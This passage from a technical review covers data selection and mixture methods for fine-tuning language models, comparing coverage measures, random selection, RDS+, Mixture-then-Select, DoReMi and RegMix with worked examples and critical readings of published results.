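When TAGS penalises a selection whose tags differ from a benchmark's, it selects for coverage. A set covers the pool if it contains the same kinds of example in similar proportions, and it covers a target task if it contains something relevant to each kind of question the model will face. These two kinds of coverage can conflict. If 2% of a pool is Python code, a representative set of 1,000 examples has only about 20 coding examples, probably too few for a developer who wants a programming assistant.

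### Measuring coverage of the pool

One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between cluster shares. The developer embeds the pool and divides it into clusters. For each cluster j, P_j is its share of the pool, Q_j is its share of the chosen set, and M_j is the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ P_j log₂(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ Q_j log₂(Q_j / M_j)

The divergence is zero when each cluster makes up the same share of the selected set as of the pool, and it approaches 1 bit when the whole set comes from a very small part of the pool.

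Suppose a pool is half mathematics and half chat, and every chosen example is mathematics. P is (0.5, 0.5), Q is (1, 0) and M is (0.75, 0.25). The first half of the formula gives about 0.10 and the second about 0.21, so the divergence is about 0.31 bits. A set that was 60% mathematics would have a divergence of only 0.007 bits. The result depends on how fine the clusters are. If all the chosen mathematics were about fractions, one cluster for mathematics and one for chat wouldn't reveal it, but a few hundred smaller clusters probably would.

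Facility location needs no clusters. It takes each example in the pool, finds its closest match in the chosen set, and adds up the similarities:

F(S) = Σ_{i in pool} max_{j in S} s_ij

The name "facility location" comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats pool examples as clients and chosen examples as facilities. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) describes facility location alongside k-center selection, which instead minimises the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest chosen example. A single outlier can therefore decide the outcome of k-center selection.

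Suppose a pool has five mathematics examples and five chat examples, with a similarity of 0.8 within a subject, 0.1 between subjects, and 1 between an example and itself. Choosing two mathematics examples gives a facility location score of 2 + 3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.9, while choosing one of each gives 2 + 8 × 0.8 = 8.4. Facility location is submodular and never falls as the set grows, so greedy selection has the 63% guarantee. The score can also be combined with per-sample quality scores. Chen and colleagues note in their paper on MIG that an earlier method, QDIT, adds the two.

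Counting each example's similarity to itself as 1 causes a problem, however. Suppose the pool also contains a garbled string that resembles nothing else. Once the set has one mathematics example and one chat example, another mathematics example adds only 0.2, because the set already covers it at 0.8. The garbled string adds 1, because it covers itself perfectly, so greedy selection takes it next. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) analyses this weakness and corrects it by not letting an example count towards its own coverage, so the garbled string adds nothing. The corrected measure keeps the 63% guarantee. In the paper's tests, it did better than the original measure but worse than the paper's own selector.

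Whether coverage or diversity matters more may depend on the budget for each task. *SMART* (2024) tested several measures for choosing 200,000 instruction examples for Llama-2-7B. Facility location worked best when the budget was spread over many tasks, with few examples for each. With fewer tasks and more examples for each, the log-determinant and graph cut, which penalises similarity among the chosen examples, did better. According to the paper, a small set of examples has to be typical of its task, while a larger set can contain more repetition.

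### Difficulty scores against random choice

Pandia and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to explain why difficulty scores so often fail. They ranked three multiple-choice datasets by five such scores and trained two models on the hardest 1% to 75% of each. Random choice was consistently competitive and often the best method, and it had the lowest divergence from the full dataset in every setting. Selections that matched the full dataset more closely tended to produce more accurate models. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy, computed separately for each pair of model and dataset, ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

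These correlations are less informative than they look, because each one combines selections of every size. Larger selections score higher, at least until the gains level off at around half of the data. They also resemble the pool more, however the developer chooses them. In the pool that is half mathematics and half chat, a small selection can have a divergence of 0.31 bits, but a selection of 75% can't exceed 0.02, even if everything it leaves out is mathematics. Size alone would therefore produce a negative correlation, even if coverage had no effect on accuracy. Correlations computed separately at each size would be more convincing. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causality.

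They also tested coverage more directly, with a selector that divides the data into as many clusters as the budget allows examples and takes one at random from each. It generally did better than the difficulty scores and about as well as random choice. When they instead took the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster, accuracy did not improve, and it fell at small budgets. This comparison is better evidence against selecting by difficulty than the correlations are, because both versions spread their choices over the same clusters.

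### Tulu 3, where coverage sometimes loses

Pandia and colleagues expected coverage to matter more in a pool with many domains, so they repeated the test on 50,000 examples from Tulu 3 with a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2. They measured accuracy on MMLU, on BBH, which contains hard reasoning problems, and on HumanEval, where the model must write working Python functions.

| Test and method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | All data |
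|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| MMLU, coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| BBH, random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| BBH, coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval, random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval, coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

The coverage selector beat random choice in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied one, with an average lead of 0.7 points. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that it outperforms all other methods on Tulu 3. It lost to random choice on HumanEval by 0.3 points at the 1% budget and 4.7 points at 5%, and on BBH by 0.7 points at 15%. Two of the difficulty scores also beat it on BBH at 5%. The HumanEval results are very noisy, since doubling the random selection from 5% to 10% lowered the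 score by 5.4 points, so differences on that test mean little. The MMLU results are steadier and favour coverage at every budget.

Pandia and colleagues suggest that random choice does worse here because it is less likely to give a balanced set when the pool is varied. But a random draw reproduces the shares of large domains quite accurately, even with 500 examples. Taking one example from each cluster instead gives a small cluster as much weight as a large one, so the gain may come from changing the pool's proportions. This would be worse coverage as measured by the divergence. For example, if two clusters hold 90% and 10% of a pool, the divergence is 0.15 bits for one example from each cluster but only 0.05 bits for two examples from the larger cluster.

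### Random choice on large pools

Two studies from 2024 had already made random choice a baseline that was hard to ignore. The larger one, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024, not the group behind LESS), chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million, and another 10,000 from about 440,000 WildChat conversations. It compared six methods, including LESS and instruction-following difficulty, with five random draws, on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. No method was significantly better than random choice. Two random draws could differ by more than two points on the same model and pool, so a selector compared with a single draw might win by luck.

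On OpenHermes, choosing the highest-scoring examples within each cluster instead of from the whole pool raised the average in six of eight comparisons. The gains were largest for a method that picks the responses with the highest loss, whose average rose from 47.6 to 52.5 on Llama 3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 on Qwen2. However, none of the eight results with clustering reached the average of the random draws, 53.0 for Llama 3 and 58.1 for Qwen2. Narrow coverage therefore explains part of the scores' failure, but probably not all of it, because scores can also pick poor examples within each cluster. Length was the only simple score that worked. Choosing examples by token count from each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size, gave Llama 3 an average of 56.2, above all five random draws, but made no clear difference to Qwen2.

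Diddee and Ippolito tested four selection strategies in more than 60 configurations with an early LLaMA model. Only DEITA consistently beat random choice on AlpacaEval, and no strategy did so consistently across all the benchmarks. Rankings also changed with the budget. Instruction-following difficulty was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly and the worst for choosing 10,000. But Diddee and Ippolito also drew random sets from the examples that no strategy had chosen. Those sets did worse than the others in most evaluations, so the scores did help identify useful examples.

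Ivison and colleagues moved the comparison to the scale developers use to train real assistants, selecting up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. The pool contained the full versions of the datasets used for Tulu 2, an earlier open model. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B trained on 326,000 examples, the size of the set Tulu 2's developers put together by hand. The average covers seven tasks, two of which the table also lists separately.

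| How the 326,000 examples were chosen | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in the pool's own proportions | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| Highest instruction-following difficulty | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |
| Tulu 2's hand-made mixture | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |

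Selecting data by instruction-following difficulty shows how poor coverage of the target tasks can hurt performance. It gave the best AlpacaEval score in the table but a very poor score on SQuAD, where the model has to answer questions from a passage. An experimenter who measured only chat would have missed this weakness and ranked the method first.

Selecting by some scores also worked less well as the pool grew. Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for one task at a time, from either a pool of 200,000 or the full 5.8 million. With the larger pool, the average result fell from 38.7 to 35.8 for instruction-following difficulty and from 34.2 to 30.4 for highest perplexity, but barely changed for random selection. One likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool but only the top 0.2% of the larger one. If the highest scores tend to belong to odd or broken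 examples, a larger pool supplies more of them.

In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared score-based selection with random selection on a pool that was already fairly clean. Their paper, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describes training models to reason in Greek. They scored each chain of reasoning for its structure, such as whether the writer noticed and corrected mistakes. A model trained on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples scored 69.5 on their Greek benchmark, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on 15,607 random examples from the same pool and 69.5 for a model trained on all 62,562.

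The experiment can't support their conclusion that "data selection does nothing". In a separate test, changing only the random seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of two or three points. They had also generated most of the reasoning themselves and discarded any that reached a wrong answer, so the style score was used to select from examples that had mostly been filtered for correctness already.

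### RDS+ and the value of taking turns

RDS+, the best method in Ivison and colleagues' study, is a per-sample score that beat random choice. It ranks examples by their similarity to the target tasks, in these steps:

1. Collect some examples of each target task to serve as queries. The number ranged from 8 for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD.
2. Run the queries and every pool example through a language model, and average the activations of its last layer over the tokens. Later tokens get more weight, because their activations reflect more of the text.
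3. Compute the cosine similarity between every query and every pool example.
4. For each task, score a pool example by its similarity to the closest query.
5. Go round the tasks in turn, each time adding the highest-scoring example that is not yet in the set, until the budget is full.

The last step takes the same number of picks for each task, which balances the set across tasks but not across the queries within a task. If one SQuAD query has thousands of close matches, they can take up most of SQuAD's share. When Ivison and colleagues selected data for a single task, they instead took picks for each query in turn. They had removed exact duplicates from the pool beforehand, but neither version discounts near-copies.

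Much of the method's advantage comes from selecting examples for each task in turn. Ivison and colleagues also tried ordinary top-k selection, averaging each example's scores over the seven tasks and keeping the examples with the highest averages. The model's average fell from 50.9 to 47.9, only 0.4 above random selection with equal numbers from each source. They traced the drop to differences in scale. Similarities to GSM8K queries were consistently higher than those to AlpacaEval queries, so examples useful for mathematics probably dominated the averaged ranking. The same change lowered another embedding method's average from 48.0 to 44.9. These are single training runs, but each comparison keeps the scores, pool and budget the same and changes only how the scores are used to select examples. Few other experiments in this literature do this.

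RDS+ also sees examples of the tests, which random choice does not. To find out how much this helped, Ivison and colleagues replaced these examples, which RDS+ uses as queries, with requests from other sources. Queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, still gave an average of 50.4, while queries from WildChat gave 47.8, about the same as balanced random choice. The choice of queries mattered far more on the Tulu 3 pool with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. There, RDS+ scored 76.1 with queries from the target tasks, and random choice scored 74.7. With Arena Hard queries, RDS+ scored only 67.3, much worse than random choice, and its result on the multilingual test TyDiQA fell from 72.1 to 49.4.

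The method also takes a lot of compute even for small selections, because the model has to process every example in the pool. Counting that compute, Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth using only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. Selections of more than a million examples gave better results than the whole pool.

### Small budgets and small targets

A developer could also measure coverage of a target with facility location, by summing over the target examples instead of the pool. This works badly when the target set is small. With nine target questions, nine good matches bring the total close to its maximum, and the measure can then hardly distinguish the remaining candidates. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* avoids this saturation with a graph cut:

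f(S) = Σ relevance(x) − λ Σ w(x, x′)

Relevance is an example's total influence on the target examples, w is the similarity of two chosen examples' gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for repetition. The penalty still separates candidates after every target question has a match. With 1,350 examples out of 270,000, the method beat LESS in every setting tested. Its lead grew as the budget shrank, as would be expected if top-k selection wastes more of a small budget, where each near-copy takes up a larger share. Most of the improvement came from the graph cut, and the rest from synthetic examples written to fill the remaining gaps.

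Random selection seems to catch up with targeted selection as budgets grow. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared the two on five tasks, at budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples. The targeted methods usually won at the smallest budgets, but random sets often matched or beat many of them at larger ones. In some settings, even the best selector did not improve on the model before fine-tuning.

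They also tested different selection rules with the same gradient scores. Picking candidates for each target example in turn tended to work best at small budgets. The rule that LESS uses, which keeps the candidates most similar to any one target example, did consistently worse on three of the five tasks. This result, like Ivison and colleagues' comparison, suggests that how a selector spreads its choices matters as well as the score.

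Nayak and colleagues found weaker support for the RDS+ representation itself. They sorted the pool into tenths by distance from the target and trained on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with gradients, loss on the target examples reliably rose with distance. With RDS+ the relationship was weak, and on BBH the most distant tenth gave the lowest loss. But a lower loss on the target examples did not always mean better answers. RDS+ was the best method for GSM8K at every budget, and it matched or beat gradients on benchmark scores with the newer Dolci-Instruct pool.

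### Filling half the set at random

If scores carry some information and random selection gives good coverage, a developer might combine the two. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, tested the simplest combination, filling half the budget with the highest-scoring examples and the other half with randomly chosen ones.

Jain and colleagues' score relies on a symmetry in the influence formula. The product of two gradients is the same in either order, so if a training step on example x lowers the loss on a validation example, a step on the validation example should lower the loss on x by about the same amount. They therefore train a model on a random part of the pool, train it a little more on the validation set, and measure how much the loss changes on each remaining candidate. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each example. The scores favoured short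 examples, so they divided the pool into ten bins by length and took equal numbers from each to ensure coverage across lengths.

They compared half-random sets with sets of only top-scoring samples in five instruction-tuning set-ups, each with a different combination of pool and target. The half-random sets generally gave a lower test loss in three set-ups, and the top-scoring sets did in the other two. On a separate task, recognising people's names in text, the half-random sets did better more often. At the largest budget, half-random sets also beat fully random ones in all five instruction-tuning set-ups, so the scores were useful.

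Jain and colleagues give two reasons why filling half the set with random examples instead of high-scoring ones can help. The random examples preserve diversity. They also keep the final set closer to the conditions under which the scores were computed, because the score, like the one in LESS, estimates how much an example would help when added to random data, not to other high-scoring examples.

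The split result suggests that the best mix depends on the pool and the target, and nobody has shown how to predict it. Jain and colleagues measured only test loss, not the quality of the models' answers. Their method beat LESS in four of the five set-ups, but they selected half the examples at random for their own method and used only the top-scoring examples for LESS, so part of that lead may come from the random half.

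### What a random draw inherits

Random selection gives each group of examples, on average, the same share of the selected set as it has of the pool, even if no one has identified the group. If 1% of a pool consists of multi-turn conversations, a random set of 10,000 examples will have about 100 of them. Selecting by score does not tend to preserve these shares, and can drop a whole group because its examples are short, easy or unlike the style the grader rates highly.

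A score that loses to random selection may have poor coverage, but it may also be selecting bad examples. Xia and colleagues found that instruction-following difficulty selected instructions averaging 42 tokens on OpenHermes, much as perplexity favoured very short responses in DEITA's comparison. Experiments that change only how the set is assembled give better evidence that coverage matters. Clustering improved results for most scores on OpenHermes, and round-robin selection raised RDS+ by three points.

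A random draw also reproduces the pool's faults. If a fifth of the responses in the pool are wrong, about a fifth of the chosen ones will be too. That would explain why random choice did so much worse on DEITA's noisy pool than on its clean one. Random selection also keeps the pool's mix of sources. Open Orca and FLAN make up about 94% of Ivison and colleagues' 5.8 million examples, so they dominate any ordinary random draw. Drawing equal numbers from each source raised the average score by three points on that pool, but made almost no difference on the Tulu 3 pool.

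The strength of random choice therefore depends on how much work people have already done on the pool. OpenHermes, Tulu 3 and the Greek reasoning data all consist of sources that someone had chosen or filtered, so a random draw benefits from those decisions. Even on Tulu 3, though, MIG and TAGS both beat a random draw by combining quality scores with coverage or diversity. *H-MSAE* (2026), which weights coverage of a hierarchy of concepts by quality, chose 50,000 of the pool's 939,000 examples and beat both random choice and the full pool at three model sizes. Its lead over rival selectors was larger on tests scored by a judge than on tests with fixed answers.

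Random selection is weakest on rare kinds of example. If one example in a thousand shows how to respond to someone in danger, a random set of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none. A random set of 10,000 would almost certainly contain some, but only about ten. A developer who needs more has to reserve part of the set for them.

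## Complementarity and the choice of mixture

A developer who reserves part of a set for one kind of example has to decide how large that part should be. Examples of the same kind overlap, so the tenth usually adds less than the first. But examples can also help each other. Suppose one training example explains how to convert miles to kilometres, another explains how to work out an average speed, and a test question asks for the speed, in kilometres per hour, of a car that covers 120 miles in two hours. A model has to have learned both steps to get the answer right. The two examples are complementary, meaning that their combined utility is greater than the sum of their separate utilities, so their interaction is positive.

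Diversity measures built on diminishing returns cannot express this. Under diminishing returns, example j adds at least as much to the empty set as it adds to a set that already contains i. If the empty set has a value of zero, this means

f({j}) ≥ f({i, j}) − f({i})

and therefore f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) ≤ 0. No pair can have a positive interaction. This applies to tag coverage, facility location and MIG's information gain. Such a measure might pick both the conversion example and the speed example because they differ, but it would never value the pair above the sum of its parts.

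### How common complementarity is

Complementarity can come from the way a developer combines test results. Suppose utility is the smaller of the improvements on mathematics and code. One example improves mathematics by 4 and code by 1, and another improves mathematics by 1 and code by 4. Each has a utility of 1 alone. If their effects add up, the pair improves both subjects by 5 and has a utility of 5. The interaction is the extra 3 beyond their separate utilities, even though neither example made the other more effective. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the improvements, so any positive interaction they find must come from training.

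Zhang and colleagues measured interactions directly in a pilot with 40 examples, ten each from sets of general instructions, mathematics, code and science questions. With Qwen3-8B, 38 of 60 pairs from different subjects had a positive interaction. With two smaller models, of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, none did. They conclude that complementarity emerges as models grow. The evidence for this is thin, because about 30 of the 60 interactions would be positive if they were only noise around zero. The average interaction was also tiny, between 0.002 and 0.003 on three of the tasks and −0.004 on the fourth.

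On a larger pool, they averaged each pair's interaction over four tasks and compared it with the average over four others. Across about 5,000 pairs, the two averages correlated at 0.90. This suggests that the interactions are real, although both averages probably come from the same training runs, so a lucky run would raise both.

The pilot also tested whether knowing the interactions helps. When choosing 10 examples, a greedy rule that used the measured interactions scored 0.250, against 0.240 for a determinantal point process, which only discourages choosing similar examples. When choosing 5, 15 or 20 examples, their scores differed by at most 0.002. Accounting for complementarity therefore improved little on selecting for diversity alone in this small test.

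### How Mixture-then-Select works

A pool of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many to measure. Zhang and colleagues work with the average interaction between whole domains instead, such as mathematics and dialogue. The contribution of these averages depends only on how many examples the set takes from each domain. Their method, Mixture-then-Select, has six steps:

1. Split the pool into domains. The experiments drew on 13 public datasets and used the source of each example to assign it to one of eight domains: mathematics, code, general questions, dialogue, reasoning, language-processing tasks, complex instructions and creative writing.
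2. Score each example separately. Any per-sample score will do, but the main results use an "oracle" score from a calibration on the model that the developer will train.
3. Fine-tune the model on trial sets with different mixtures, and measure the utility of each. The experiments included 50 trial sets of 500 examples. Most had random mixtures, eight were dominated by one domain, and two were balanced.
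4. Fit a predictor of utility to the results. Its inputs are each domain's share of the set, the evenness of the mixture, and the mean and spread of the examples' scores.
5. Choose the number of examples from each domain that gives the highest predicted utility.
6. Fill each domain's quota with its highest-scoring examples.

The experiments used a shortcut for step 5. The program repeatedly added whichever example most raised the predicted utility, then kept only the number of examples from each domain. For a budget of 1,000, these counts favoured dialogue, creative writing and general questions. Top-k selection with the same scores chose mostly mathematics and language-processing tasks, almost the opposite mixture.

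Step 6 is ordinary top-k selection, so the method does not discount overlap within a domain. For example, it would select both mathematics questions about converting 20 miles if they scored highly enough.

### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the chosen set falls short of the best set of the same size. The bound grows in proportion to the number of examples chosen and does not depend on the size of the pool. It accounts for what the method ignores, such as pairs whose interaction differs from the average for their domains.

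The proof assumes that the predictor is accurate enough to find exactly the right domain counts, and that adding examples never lowers utility. The experiments contradict the second assumption, because training on all 50,000 examples gave a lower utility than training on 1,000 of them. The guarantee is also too loose to be useful for a set of 1,000 examples. Utility here is the share of the model's original loss that training removes, so it cannot exceed 1, but with the constants that the researchers estimated from their data, the guarantee allows a shortfall of more than 1. They acknowledge that the constants are pessimistic and offer the theorem to explain how errors grow, not to predict their size.

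### Results against simpler rules

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of the 50,000 examples. They repeated it with 3,500 examples from a pool of 200,000. Equal allocation divides the budget evenly among the eight domains and takes the highest-scoring examples in each.

| Selection rule | 1,000 of 50,000 | 3,500 of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-then-Select | 0.694 | 0.718 |
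| Equal allocation | 0.666 | 0.694 |
| Top-k selection with the same scores | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| Determinantal point process | 0.581 | 0.612 |
| Facility location | 0.554 | 0.586 |
| Random choice | 0.549 | 0.567 |
| LESS | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| DEITA | 0.531 | 0.579 |
| The whole pool | 0.548 | 0.581 |

The first three rules use the same scores and differ only in how many examples they take from each domain, so comparing them isolates the effect of the mixture. Equal allocation achieves about 70% of the gain over top-k selection, even though it uses no information about which domains combine well. The test favors equal allocation because utility is the unweighted average over the same eight domains. Mixture-then-Select kept its lead when the researchers tripled the weight of one domain at a time.

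The size of that lead is uncertain. It is 0.028 in the main results but 0.073 in a breakdown by domain for the same model, pool and budget, where equal allocation averages 0.620 instead of 0.666. In a sweep of seven budgets, the lead was statistically significant only at 1,000 examples. At 500, Mixture-then-Select scored 0.601, below equal allocation's 0.666. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to having too few examples in each of the eight domains for the domains to help one another, but equal allocation spreads its examples just as thinly. The trial sets also had 500 examples each, so the predictor should have been most reliable at this size.

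A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that domains interact. It simulated a buyer choosing among 15 bundles of 50 examples, in mathematics, code and general questions. When the buyer chose by adding up the utility that each domain had achieved alone, raising the budget from 15% to 25% of the total cost lowered the resulting utility from 0.197 to 0.137. Choosing among the same allocations by their measured joint utility gave 0.229 at the lower budget and 0.249 at the higher one. Measuring joint utility requires training on every affordable allocation, which is feasible with three domains and five bundles in each but not with a realistic pool.

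### The cost of good scores

Equal allocation and Mixture-then-Select use the same amount of compute once calibration is included. The paper lists 0.58 GPU-hours for equal allocation and 16.58 for Mixture-then-Select, both including five training runs. The 0.58 leaves out the 16 hours of calibration needed to produce the oracle scores, which equal allocation also used.

Equal allocation had mixed results with a score that takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues tried EL2N, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct tokens. With EL2N scores and 1,000 examples, equal allocation got 0.567, the same as top-k selection and only slightly better than random choice. On the larger pool, it beat top-k selection by 0.639 to 0.598.

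Mixture-then-Select reached 0.597 with EL2N scores and 1,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues state that these scores, which take little compute, recover 97% of the utility the method reaches with oracle scores, but that figure comes from a run with 5,000 examples. In the two settings of the main results, the proportions are 86% and 94%. Random choice reaches 79% in the setting where EL2N reaches 86%, so EL2N recovered only a third of the gain that oracle scores give over random choice.

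### Benchmarks and a second model

The differences are smaller on benchmarks than on held-out loss. Mixture-then-Select's utility is 27% higher than LESS's, but it averages 67.9% over five benchmarks, against 65.2% for LESS. On MMLU, the two are 0.1 points apart. In a separate evaluation, a Qwen3-8B model trained on a Mixture-then-Select set scored 70.6% on MMLU, lower than any method in the main benchmark comparison, so a difference of about a point means little. The main comparison also leaves out equal allocation, the strongest competing method on utility.

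Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on sets chosen with Qwen3-8B. Many of the sets had negative utility, meaning that the model predicted held-out responses worse than before fine-tuning. The top-k set had a utility of −0.203 and the LESS set −0.238, compared with 0.076 for a random set.

Mixture-then-Select reached 0.281 and equal allocation 0.190, but the researchers had rescored the examples with the Llama model for these two methods. When they reused the original Mixture-then-Select set unchanged, it did no better than equal allocation. Scores can therefore transfer badly between models, contrary to what Xia and colleagues found for LESS. The experiment doesn't show how top-k selection would have done with fresh scores. The mixture seems to transfer better than the scores, because the 0.281 came from combining Qwen's domain counts with Llama's scores.

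### DoReMi and RegMix

Developers already used small models to choose mixtures for pretraining. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, train two small models. The first learns from a default mixture and serves as a reference. While the second trains, the program repeatedly updates the weight α of each domain i:

α_i ← α_i exp(η λ_i), then rescale all the weights to add up to 1

Here η is a step size and λ_i is the excess loss, the amount by which the second model's loss on domain i exceeds the reference model's. Weight moves towards domains that the reference model has learned and the second model hasn't. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for training a large model.

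In DoReMi, Xie and colleagues used two models of 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model of 8 billion, drawing on the 22 domains of the Pile, a text collection. Compared with the default mixture, average accuracy on five tests rose by 6.5 points, and the large model got better at predicting text in every domain, including those given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that the improvement across all domains came partly from complementarity between domains and partly from some domains needing little data.

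The later *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 Pile domains. It fitted a regression that predicts loss from the mixture, used it to search for good mixtures, and averaged the best 100. Mixture-then-Select's trial runs follow much the same plan. To test the predictions, *RegMix* also trained 64 models of a billion parameters on other mixtures. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.97 for a regression that allows interactions between domains and 0.88 for a linear one, which does not, so adding up the effects of the domains gets most of the ranking right.

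A billion-parameter model trained on the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 tests, compared with 46.8 for DoReMi's published weights and 45.1 for the mixture chosen by the Pile's creators. Finding the RegMix mixture took about a tenth of DoReMi's compute. But a model trained on the Pile's web text alone, which required no search, also averaged 46.8.

Trial models can be too small. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of mixing methods for Olmo 3, found that models with a million parameters ranked mixtures much less reliably than models with 15 million or more. RegMix's models nominally had a million parameters, but its public code suggests they had closer to 15 million. *Olmix* also found that the number of trial runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and it recommends at least three runs per domain.

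### Equal allocation as a rival

When Zhang and colleagues applied these mixture methods to their instruction pool, with the same scores within each domain, RegMix reached a utility of 0.657 and DoReMi 0.627, both below the 0.666 for equal allocation. *Aioli* (2024) similarly reports that in language modelling, no earlier mixing method consistently beat stratified sampling, which draws equally from every group. The paper's own method beat stratified sampling on all six datasets.

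Equal allocation can also fail badly. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) mixed preference datasets for different aims. Their method trains a specialist model on each dataset, then trains a general model with DPO, giving more weight to datasets on which the general model's loss is furthest above the specialist's. They tested two versions, one that reweights the loss and one that changes how often each dataset is sampled. The table gives the better of the two, as an average over helpfulness tests plus tests of the other aims.

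| Preference data | All data pooled | Equal sampling | Adaptive mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| All three | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 |

Equal sampling nearly matched adaptive mixing when the aims were helpfulness and harmlessness, but with all three aims it lowered the score on one coding test from 49.9% before preference training to 27.7%. Training on the harmlessness data alone gave a perfect score on a toxicity test but reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.6% to 6.7%. A developer who wants a safe and useful model therefore can't judge a preference dataset without knowing what else will be in the mixture.

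### Who draws the domains

All these methods start from predefined domains. Zhang and colleagues tested two other ways of dividing their pool. When they merged the eight domains into four, Mixture-then-Select scored 0.646 and equal allocation 0.625. When they replaced the domains with eight automatic clusters, based on which tasks each example helped, the scores were 0.580 and 0.562.

They emphasise that Mixture-then-Select stayed ahead both times. But switching to the automatic clusters lowered each method's score by more than 0.1, about four times the original lead of 0.028. With those clusters, both methods scored below top-k selection without domains (0.603), so poorly drawn domains can be worse than none.

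The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) proposes that the contents of a domain should be similar and that different domains should clearly differ, but this does not specify which kind of similarity matters. For web text, *Topic Over Source* (2025) grouped documents by topic instead of source and found that simple hand-set weights over 12 topics beat more elaborate mixing methods. *Organize the Web* (2025) treats topic and format as separate ways to divide text, since a tutorial and a news report can cover the same subject. Automatically clustering embeddings produced groups that matched topic much more closely than format, so a developer who relies on these clusters could miss an imbalance in format.

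The same choice arises with instruction data. *R&B* (2025) regrouped a dataset that people had sorted by task, such as brainstorming or classification, and the new clusters were organised mainly by subject, including one about music. *GradientSpace* (2025) grouped examples by their gradients, and the clusters mixed finance with code and mathematics with programming. The paper takes this as a sign that different kinds of instruction reinforce each other. GREATS, the selector that Jiao and Xiong tested, treats the same agreement between gradients as redundancy and penalises it. Agreement alone doesn't show whether two examples reinforce each other or are redundant, because that depends on whether the model can still learn something from the second after training on the first.

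Dividing the data into more domains may allow larger gains. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that DoReMi did better on the Pile, which has 22 domains, than on a dataset with eight, where DoReMi's first round performed only as well as equal weights. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of domains may not be the cause. More domains also require more trial runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1,000 domains would take about 125 times as many measurements as eight, and they recommend grouping related tasks.

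Developers also add and revise datasets, which changes the domains. Chen and colleagues handle this by keeping the old proportions among the unchanged domains and relearning only the rest. Over five updates, this kept 95% of the gain from relearning all the proportions each time and needed 74% fewer trial runs.

### Scores within a domain

Zhang and colleagues' results for 1,000 examples suggest that the mixture and the scores matter about equally, although they conclude that the mixture matters more. With oracle scores, moving from top-k selection to Mixture-then-Select raised utility by 0.091. Within Mixture-then-Select, replacing EL2N scores with oracle scores raised it by 0.097. Under equal allocation, which fixed the number of examples from each domain, the better scores raised utility from 0.567 to 0.666.

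Per-sample scores are therefore still useful within each domain. Once a developer has decided to take 125 mathematics examples, scores can help them choose which ones. Comparing mathematics examples only with one another also avoids the problem Ivison and colleagues found with averaged scores, where similarities were higher for some tasks than others.

One later test suggests that a good mixture can sometimes make up for having no scores. In a variant of Mixture-then-Select, Zhang and colleagues averaged the learned mixture with the pool's proportions and picked examples at random within each domain. They made 30% of the domain labels ambiguous, reassigned those examples by embedding, and compared the variant with equal allocation, which still used scores. The variant averaged 64.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for equal allocation. This was one of two conditions the researchers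 chose to highlight, each with three training seeds. Because the two methods differed in both mixture and scoring, the comparison can't separate the effects of each. A direct test would keep the learned mixture fixed and, within each domain, compare random choice, ranking by score, and ranking with a discount for near-copies.

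## Coherence among examples

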